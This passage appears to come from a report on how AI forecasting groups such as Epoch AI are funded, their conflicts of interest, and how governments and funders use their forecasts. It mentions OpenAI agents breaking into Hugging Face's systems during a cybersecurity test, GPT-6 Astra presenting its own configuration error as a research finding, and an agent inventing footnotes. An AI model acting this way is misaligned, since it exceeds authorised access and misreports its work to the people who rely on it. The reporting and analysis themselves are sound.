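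## Who pays for AI forecasting and where interests conflict

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2040 against the outcome, so it helps to know who pays the forecasters. The nonprofits have different interests from the banks and consultancies. Much of the nonprofits' money comes from a few donors, some of whom also own shares in AI companies.

### Epoch AI's accounts

Epoch AI publishes a detailed record of its income, which lists donations of $70,000 or more (the threshold was $100,000 in *Our Funding*, an older version of the page). Nine of the listed grants come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

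| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
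| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These grants from Coefficient add up to about $47.8 million, or about 96 percent of all donations with a published amount. Nearly half of that money came in October 2026. The other donors with published amounts gave about $2.2 million in total. That includes $646,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on the dangers of AI, and another $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who finances that fund.

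That percentage leaves out smaller donations, a grant of unstated size from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, investment returns, and client payments. Epoch AI raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, 40 percent more than the year before, so it raised about $17.7 million over the two years. The listed donations for those years come to $14.2 million, of which Coefficient gave $12.7 million. Clients and unlisted donors would then account for the other $3.5 million, a fifth of the total, and Coefficient's share would be about 72 percent. These estimates are rough because Epoch may count some grants in a different year from the one it lists.

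Epoch names its clients but not what they paid, and it may omit jobs worth less than $30,000. Its clients include four of the companies whose models it evaluates.

| Client | Paid work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024–25); auditing its data and building a verifier for *FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | The report on AI in 2030; the "Rosetta Stone" paper on combining benchmarks; evaluations of mathematical ability (2025 and 2026) |
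| xAI | An evaluation of Grok 4's mathematics (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm | Consultations (2025–26) |
| EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |

Google DeepMind commissioned the work that produced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch now uses to rank DeepMind's models against their rivals. The index uses a formula fitted to dozens of benchmarks, which leaves little room to favor a client except in the choice of benchmarks.

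Epoch also puts part of its funds into AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks will do well in the scenarios where its work matters most, so it will have more money when it needs it. This is a sensible hedge, but it also means Epoch gains when investors become more optimistic about AI, and investors read its estimates of chip sales and data center construction. Its funding page doesn't list the stocks or their value, so outsiders can't judge how large this interest is.

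### The FrontierMath dispute

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and can see most of the solutions. Epoch may test any company's models on them but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

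More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They signed confidentiality agreements and had to keep their work out of email and shared online editors, so that no AI company could train on it. Most did not know that an AI company was paying for the work and would receive it.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Its contract barred it from revealing OpenAI's role without permission, which Epoch had requested before the announcement but didn't receive until shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25.2 percent, compared with a previous best of 2.0 percent. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but still didn't disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the answers.

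In January 2025, a contractor argued in the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch should have disclosed the funding, and that contributors had a right to know before agreeing to the work whether it might help a company build more capable AI.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that this had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who was paying and what OpenAI could see. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

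Readers asked why Epoch had not put this promise in writing. One of the mathematicians answered that even a written promise would be hard to check. Others made the critics' strongest point, which was that a promise about training missed the main problem. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try it on hundreds of small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score, without ever training on the problems. A rival that gets only one score for each finished model can't do this. Some readers who agreed that Epoch had handled the disclosure badly still thought the benchmark did more good by informing the public than harm by helping OpenAI.

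Epoch's fuller statement clarified its share of the blame. The contract had barred it from naming OpenAI publicly but did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch had told some contributors but not others. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, later wrote that only those who explicitly asked had found out.

Epoch's main technical safeguard was a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu's reply gave the impression that this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that it was still in development. He believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The set has 50 problems, which limits what it can reveal. The usual formula for the sampling error of a test score is:

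Standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model's true success rate is 25 percent, the standard error on a 50-problem test is about 6 points, so its score would normally fall between 13 and 37 percent. A test of this size could reveal that a model had memorized the answers, but it could easily fail to detect an advantage of five or ten points.

In June 2025, Sevilla committed Epoch to keeping ownership of future benchmarks, giving AI companies equal access to them, telling all contributors who is paying, and naming the funders at release. He also acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. The ownership and access commitments did not cover FrontierMath's hardest tier, which OpenAI had also commissioned. That tier has 50 problems, and Epoch holds back the solutions to 20 of them.

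The dispute matters for forecasting because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the 2025 survey of AI progress both included questions about FrontierMath scores. If o3's result had been inflated, forecasters would have started from a false baseline. The broader improvement was real, though, since AI has since solved famous open problems that had no existing solutions to copy.

### The departure to Mechanize

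By early June 2025, Besiroglu and three other employees had left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that develops data for training AI to automate work. Their move strengthened a concern that critics of FrontierMath had already raised, that research funded as a public service could speed up AI development. People who have spent years studying which tasks AI can't yet do know a lot about what training data developers would buy.

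Epoch AI answered that its purpose is not to start companies. It said its staff hold very different views about AI and will sometimes leave to act on them. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Epoch may negotiate a fair price with former employees who want to make money from work they did there.

Epoch says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good and acknowledges that some of its projects may advance the technology. It has acted consistently with this position, but the position gives donors who want only to reduce risk little assurance about what their money will eventually support. Nothing suggests that the founders of Mechanize slanted their earlier research to suit a future business, but readers of their work on automation should know that they later had a financial interest in the subject.

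### The other groups' donors

Coefficient is also a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute. Its largest award, in February 2025, was $10.08 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute*. An earlier three-year award was $6.3 million, and another of $1.07 million paid for the expert panel that became LEAP. Four smaller awards, including $100,000 for a benchmark of AI systems' forecasting and the $75,000 contest prize, bring the total to about $17.8 million.

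The AI Futures Project says its main supporters are the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not identify. In September 2025, it reported receiving $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors.

METR, whose time horizons feed into several timeline models, has a much longer list of donors. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes parallel work by RAND under the same award. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU AI Office. AI Impacts, with a staff of three, needs far less money than any of these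 groups.

AI forecasting organizations share some donors, but no single donor funds them all. Coefficient is a major funder of Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute, but neither METR nor the AI Futures Project lists it as a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports Epoch, METR and the AI Futures Project, and Schmidt Sciences supports Epoch and METR.

Epoch depends the most on a single donor, Coefficient, which it would struggle to replace. But the October 2026 grant alone would cover more than four years of spending at Epoch's 2025 level of $5 million a year. That gives Epoch some freedom to publish findings Coefficient dislikes, at least until it needs another grant.

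### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. His stake was expected to be worth billions, according to a New York Times article on the company's November 2026 stock market debut (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and he has said publicly that AI is advancing too fast for society to control.

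Open Philanthropy also has family and staff ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he led the rewriting of Anthropic's main safety policy in early 2026. Joseph Carlsmith, who came to lead the team behind the foundation's forecasting reports, announced his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). The foundation also gave OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021.

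Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and from trading on confidential information. The rules cover individual stocks and bets on prediction markets. They are sensible rules for employees, but they don't remove the financial interest of the people whose fortune pays for most of the grants. The foundation has acknowledged that it controls a large share of AI safety funding, and it has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

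Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." But Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her organization for that reason. Transformer, which reported the accusation, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder.

It's hard to say which way a stake in Anthropic would bias a forecast. A prediction that AI will soon do most work could raise the company's value, while a prediction of catastrophe could bring regulation that lowers it. The forecasting groups have published both kinds of prediction, sometimes in the same document.

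The financial link will probably grow stronger. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity and its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Smith expects Coefficient to be one of two main channels for the new money from AI. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI will then rise and fall with AI companies' share prices. A convincing forecast of slow progress could lower the value of the shares that would fund the forecasters' salaries.

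### How money could bias a forecast

Donors and clients influence which questions the groups study. Open Philanthropy paid for LEAP because it wanted experts' forecasts of AI progress, and the investment firm Sequoia paid Epoch to study how far reinforcement learning could scale. Even if every answer is honest, the published work can still reflect what funders find interesting. Coefficient has less influence over Epoch's choice of questions than Epoch's dependence on it suggests, because about 93 percent of the money it gives Epoch is general support that Epoch can spend as it chooses. Epoch also considers whether each paid project will improve public understanding of AI and whether it can publish the results.

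Job prospects could also subtly influence forecasts. An analyst who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to annoy it, and the company can usually pay more. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR must compete directly with AI companies for staff. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both moved to AI companies, but this doesn't show that either changed a forecast to suit a future employer. Kokotajlo went the other way, leaving OpenAI and then criticizing it. Moves between forecasting groups, such as Cotra's from Open Philanthropy to METR, are more likely to spread shared assumptions than to serve any one company.

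The best evidence of outside influence concerns access to companies' data. OpenAI's contract kept the company's role in FrontierMath secret until OpenAI was ready to announce o3, and Anthropic took most of the evidence METR found most informative out of METR's report on its research. In both cases a company limited what readers could learn, though nobody has shown that doing so changed a conclusion. Epoch has hesitated to test models before release because confidentiality agreements might stop it from sharing what it learns.

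METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free computing time on their models. Barnes has listed this access among METR's conflicting incentives, since a company could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. METR used to be open to donations from AI companies' employees if they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. It also promises that METR's reports will disclose any conflict METR can't remove. Karnofsky was once an unpaid adviser, but METR's *Holden Karnofsky* notes that he no longer has any affiliation.

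There is no documented case of a funder pressing one of these groups to change a forecast. The best test is the Forecasting Research Institute, whose 2022 tournament found that superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI far below the level that had led Open Philanthropy to fund AI safety. The foundation gave the write-up a prize and then made the institute a grant 60 percent larger than its earlier one. The dates that groups give for AGI don't track their funding either. Coefficient pays for the panel whose experts gave a conditional median of 2050, while the AI Futures Project, which names other donors, publishes some of the earliest dates.

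Since June 2025, the conditions Epoch considers before taking on a client have included full editorial independence. Epoch prefers to publish its work but makes exceptions, mainly for governments with sensitive questions. Rules like these protect against a client who asks an analyst to change a number. They are less useful against self-censorship, because an analyst who quietly drops an awkward question leaves no record of it.

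## How governments and philanthropic funders use the forecasts

In its review of 2025, Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions of its work and 13 commissioned research projects and consultations. These figures show that people read the group's work and ask for its advice, but not that the work changed anyone's decisions. An official may cite a number to support a choice already made, or pay for advice and then ignore it. Laws that use training compute, which Epoch's best-known dataset measures, are the most promising place to look for an effect on decisions.

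### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before release. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has usually meant a more capable model.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer reports its training plans and safety tests to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
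| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", so the developer must assess and reduce serious dangers | In force |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer publishes a transparency report when it releases the model | In force |

A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change it without a new law. California combines its threshold with a test of company size. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the National Law Review.

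Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones, which are ten times higher. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months.

Neither the EU Act nor the executive order gives a source for its threshold, so it is plausible but unproven that Epoch's data influenced them. Officials settled on both numbers in late 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the American one. OpenAI had published no figure, so anyone who wanted to set a threshold relative to GPT-4 needed an outside estimate or private information from the company. The drafters could also have used someone else's estimate or simply picked round numbers. If they did use Epoch's estimate, it was one that Epoch labels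 "speculative", with a range of about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that includes both thresholds.

Epoch AI's paid work for governments came too late to influence either number. Epoch's *Funders* lists consultations for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024–25 and for the EU AI Office in 2026, though Epoch's review of 2025 already mentions the EU work. California's lawmakers chose 10²⁶ after a federal order had already used it, so they had a precedent and did not need new data.

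The clearer use of Epoch's data came later, in counting the models that a threshold covers. Epoch has published projections of how many models will pass various thresholds. A regulator can use them to judge whether a rule written for a few companies will soon apply to dozens.

### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the laws

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN notes that, according to one of Anthropic's founders, this figure includes reinforcement learning. California's law counts later training as well as the original run. Most of that year's Claude models therefore don't qualify as "frontier models" there.

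Anthropic may still be covered. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained a single model above the threshold, and Anthropic's largest models may be above it, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out. But the law requires a transparency report only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release a leading model that used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP without having to report on it. Anthropic publishes detailed reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods might not. If all of that company's models stayed below the threshold, the law would not apply to it.

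The EU's lower threshold probably still covers many of these models. Anthropic said that many had used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ FLOP but did not give individual figures, so outsiders can't be sure. In June, before this disclosure, Anthropic (2026) had also favored the lower threshold, proposing rules for developers whose models need more than 10²⁵ FLOP and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It added that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, which could make a threshold based on capabilities more sensible.

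A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Growth in spending pushes more models above it, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute:

Compute needed after t years = compute needed today / gᵗ

Here g is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. If g is 3, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A single compute threshold can't both cover only a few companies and cover every model above a certain level of danger for long, because regulators have to keep raising it to meet the first goal and keep lowering it to meet the second.

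California's Department of Technology must address this problem soon, because it has to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the first deadline as January 1, 2027, four weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the department to consider whether people other than the developer can verify which models are covered.

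Training compute does badly on that criterion. Even an Epoch estimate with the best confidence label can be three times too high, so a model that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP could appear to have used 1.5 × 10²⁶. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish audited accounts, but it is a poor measure of danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices in carrying out the law. It also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so the department's choice could matter there too.

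### Citations, consultations and briefings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, is probably the most prominent official document to draw on the forecasting groups. It uses Epoch's data on computing power and METR's time horizons to describe recent progress. More than 30 governments and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel, so the figures reach many officials who would not look them up themselves. But the report summarizes evidence and makes no policy recommendations, so even heavy use of a group's data there is only indirectly connected to any decision.

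The report and the forecasters also share some people and institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat and has paid Epoch for consultations. Girish Sastry, a named contributor to the report, gave Epoch $100,000 for robotics research in December 2025. These links are not improper, but an official who finds the same growth rate in the report and on Epoch's website should count the two as one piece of evidence.

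Consultations bring forecasters closer to decisions, but outsiders can rarely see the results. Epoch advised the EU AI Office and the British government but does not describe the advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials followed it. In 2025, Epoch also gave unpaid briefings to members of Congress, congressional staff and Britain's AI directorate.

The most detailed case involves the KIRA Center, a German think tank that relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters to compare Germany's AI computing capacity with the rest of the world's. According to Philip Fox, a policy specialist there, the resulting report informed conversations with senior German policymakers. His account connects the dataset to policymakers but not to any policy decision. It comes from a testimonial that Epoch chose to publish, and an organization raising money has little reason to publish unfavorable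 ones.

### *AI 2027* and the Senate

*AI 2027* is a scenario from a nonprofit with a handful of staff. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but the administration did not come around to the authors' views on regulation. In the fall of 2026, Senator Josh Hawley's calls for new AI rules still put him at odds with the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports.

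Hawley chaired the subcommittee hearing at which Daniel Kokotajlo testified on September 30, 2026. The hearing was about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gives his personal estimate of about a 50 percent chance that AI companies will automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028.

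That number was soon out of date. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led his team to expect this in 2027, about a year earlier than the date in the testimony. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but senators who rely on the testimony still have the older date.

Kokotajlo recommended much more transparency about what happens inside AI companies. He complained that METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents and had spent just six days on OpenAI's premises. He also recommended moving computing power away from AI research. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it, and he suggested a share such as 10 percent. To tell whether companies had really slowed down, he proposed checking whether their measured progress toward automating research had fallen below its earlier trend. The forecasters' data would then have a new use in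 checking whether a policy works.

Other witnesses came from the same small field. Chris Painter, METR's president, said about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the break-in. Epoch co-founder Marius Hobbhahn, now at Apollo Research, thought companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Two weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra had been due to speak at a private briefing for senators, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

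The senators showed more interest in liability and China than in forecast dates. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Joni Ernst argued China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls its internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley promoted a bill to make companies pay for damage their agents cause, which was not one of Kokotajlo's two recommendations. The break-in prompted the hearing, and the forecasts gave senators an idea of what could come next. Nothing in the exchange shows that a forecast changed a senator's position.

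### Neutrality and advocacy

Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, but it does point out what a policy would lead to. It gives the example of estimating how many developers a compute threshold would affect and warning that keeping the number small will require raising the threshold. The warning is a factual claim, but an official who already wants a narrow rule will hear it as advice. Even a neutral group has to choose which consequences to calculate. An analyst who wanted the rule to cover every model with dangerous abilities would instead point out that the threshold needs to fall.

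The AI Futures Project now advocates specific policies. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios, the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. In August, the organization published what it called tentative proposals for regulation in the United States.

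Two of its authors later proposed a way for companies to prove that they had shifted computing power away from making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company would record every job that runs on its chips and publish the totals. In the paper's example, research on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of the company's computing power. Dean and Larsen admit that companies could cheat the basic version, but argue that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent.

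Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that *AI 2040*'s Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. Readers who remember only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the project had moved its forecast back by 13 years. Kokotajlo has separately estimated how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A, and had already changed that estimate by the time he discussed the plan with Lawfare.

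Plan A also depends on technical forecasts that may be wrong. It would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that governments could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Anthropic's disclosure led backslashN to worry that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for dangerous use. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guessed that even with the newest methods, matching Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

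A rough calculation supports both. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak. At 40 percent utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days and drawing 40 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold a year, two years later the same job would take about 3,200 chips and 4.4 megawatts, the load of a fairly ordinary data center. Monitoring could therefore work at first, but it probably wouldn't keep working until 2040 unless governments also limit algorithmic progress or keep monitoring smaller and smaller sites.

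Nobody seems to have tested whether advocacy makes people trust the forecasts less, and the available evidence is anecdotal. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI told Epoch that people in Washington policy circles trust the organization across the usual divides because they don't suspect it of motivated reasoning. She was answering Epoch's own survey, but her explanation is believable. For example, a senator who opposes a slowdown can dismiss a 2027 forecast from people campaigning for a slowdown more easily than a chart of chip sales.

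The suspicion can be unfair. Someone who honestly expects AI to escape human control within a few years would want governments to act, so their policy views may follow from their forecast. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later during 2025, even though this weakened the case for urgency. If its members had kept quiet about policy, they would still have held the same opinions, but readers would not have known about them. The better response is to look hardest at the inputs that the forecasters chose by judgment, such as how much AI already speeds up programmers.

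CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills through June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. Personal connections may be another route to influence. Of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie report on California's law, two have since moved to Coefficient Giving, one to Anthropic and one to the California Office of Emergency Services.

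### How forecasts affect grants

Foundations can act on a forecast faster than legislatures can, because a few people control their budgets. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance and policy, told Epoch that AI timelines are a "key crux" for its AI grantmaking, and that Epoch's reports often supplied numbers for the foundation's new timelines analysis. His account is stronger evidence of influence than a citation, because he makes the funding decisions. But he did not name any grant that the foundation made, canceled or changed because of those numbers.

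A simple example shows how a forecast can be crucial and still leave most grants alone. Suppose a dollar spent on training new safety researchers does three times as much good as a dollar spent on urgent policy work, but only if AGI is at least eight years away. If AGI comes sooner, the training does no good. With p as the probability that AGI arrives within eight years, training is the better choice when:

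3 × (1 − p) > 1

This holds whenever p is below two-thirds, so a forecast that moves from 30 to 60 percent does not change the decision, but one that moves from 60 to 70 percent reverses it. Funders should therefore work out the probabilities at which their own decisions would change before paying for a more precise date.

The best-documented case of a timeline affecting funding is also one of the oldest. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained publicly why Open Philanthropy was making the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He cited the foundation staff's estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He also thought the field was neglected and the foundation was well placed to help. The estimate came four years before Cotra's model and six years before Epoch existed, so it was already influencing the foundation's funding when later, longer reports examined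 it.

Low estimates of risk have had less visible effect. The foundation kept funding AI safety after the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. In a population of eight billion, that is about 30 million expected deaths. A funder could accept that estimate and still keep the program, especially if few others were paying for the work. A forecast would change the decision only if it put the risk much lower or indicated that grants could do little to reduce it.

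The FTX Foundation might have provided a clearer test of whether forecasts affect grants. It commissioned AI estimates from Samotsvety in September 2022, while it was reconsidering its views on AI risk. It had said that changes in those views could redirect very large sums. But FTX, the exchange that financed the foundation, collapsed in November, before the estimates had much chance to affect its grants.

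## Criticism of the assumptions the groups share

Officials and funders who use these forecasts also accept the assumptions behind them. Most of the groups assume that trends in computing power and AI's abilities will continue, and that higher benchmark scores mean AI can do more real work. Some also assume that once AI can do AI research, it will soon surpass people at everything else. Those that estimate the risk of catastrophe assume that a probability can be precise enough to guide policy even when nothing like the event has ever happened.

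The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have challenged several of these assumptions. In their 2024 newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out their broader view. They see AI as a tool that spreads through society over time, not as something like a separate, superintelligent species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

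### Whether the trends will continue

The best argument for extending trends is the method's record. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Progress in 2025 and 2026 weakened the objection that AI was about to stall, and the leading critics don't rely on that objection. For example, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

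But the recent record also shows that extending a trend can mislead, because the forecast depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up in 2024, so anyone who extended the older trend underestimated later growth. Suppose an AI system has a three-hour horizon, and a forecaster wants to know when AI will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That requires 9.4 doublings, which would take five and a half years at the old rate of one every seven months, but less than three years at the newer rate of one every 3.6 months.

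The trends in computing power also can't all continue. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while sales of AI computing power have recently grown about 2.5-fold. Suppose the largest training run uses 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the run grows 4.5-fold a year and the total grows 2.5-fold, the run's share rises 1.8-fold a year, and in about five years it would need every AI chip in the world. Longer training runs would postpone this. Better algorithms could also keep capabilities rising after training compute slowed, a possibility supported by Anthropic's modest use of training compute in 2026. But recent progress does not show that training compute can keep growing at its current rate.

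Governments could also interrupt the trends, a possibility the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out. Nardo lists questions that no one can settle with a graph, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI and whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt the supply of chips. Nardo also notes that *AI 2027*, with its wide ranges and two endings, is less precise than Kokotajlo's 2021 post, even though a whole team spent months on the newer forecast and looked only two years ahead. Forecasting may have become harder, or the team may have been more candid about its uncertainty.

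### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that AI would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their view, exam results could not even show whether AI would replace workers.

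Benchmark designers have since tried to copy real jobs. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, uses tasks that hundreds of professionals helped write. Early in 2026, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, but AI's effects on the economy remained small. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho attributes this gap to the need for automatic grading, which limits benchmarks to tidy tasks with clear answers.

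Ho tested AI on three of his own tasks instead. Claude Code built a working copy of the website for Epoch's GATE model, but many of the copy's economic projections were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 drafted Epoch's article on the 2025 forecasting survey. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI system that operates a web browser, copied the main text of an article to a publishing site but made up the footnotes. Ho gave each task a 5 or 10 percent chance of success by the end of 2026. He thought the chance would reach 50 percent between late 2027 and early 2029, depending on the task.

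Epoch then ran a larger test of the idea, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October, each meeting 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented this mistake as an important finding about the models it was testing.

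Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar index scores can therefore differ a lot in usefulness, at least to Epoch. For that reason alone, a forecast that uses the index to predict when jobs will be automated should give a wide range of dates.

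The test has weaknesses of its own. It covers one small research organization, whose staff graded the work by hand, and some of the criteria reflect Epoch's house style. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to find what AI can't yet do, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks AI has learned to do, the average score will understate progress.

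Other tests that resemble paid work also show low rates of complete success. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an AI's work on freelance projects with a professional's. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of multi-week office projects with thousands of source files.

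| Test | What counts as success | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Work at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test came out |
| AA-Briefcase | Work that meets every criterion | 3% of tasks |
| Epoch's own work, November 2026 | Work that meets the standard for employees | No tasks |

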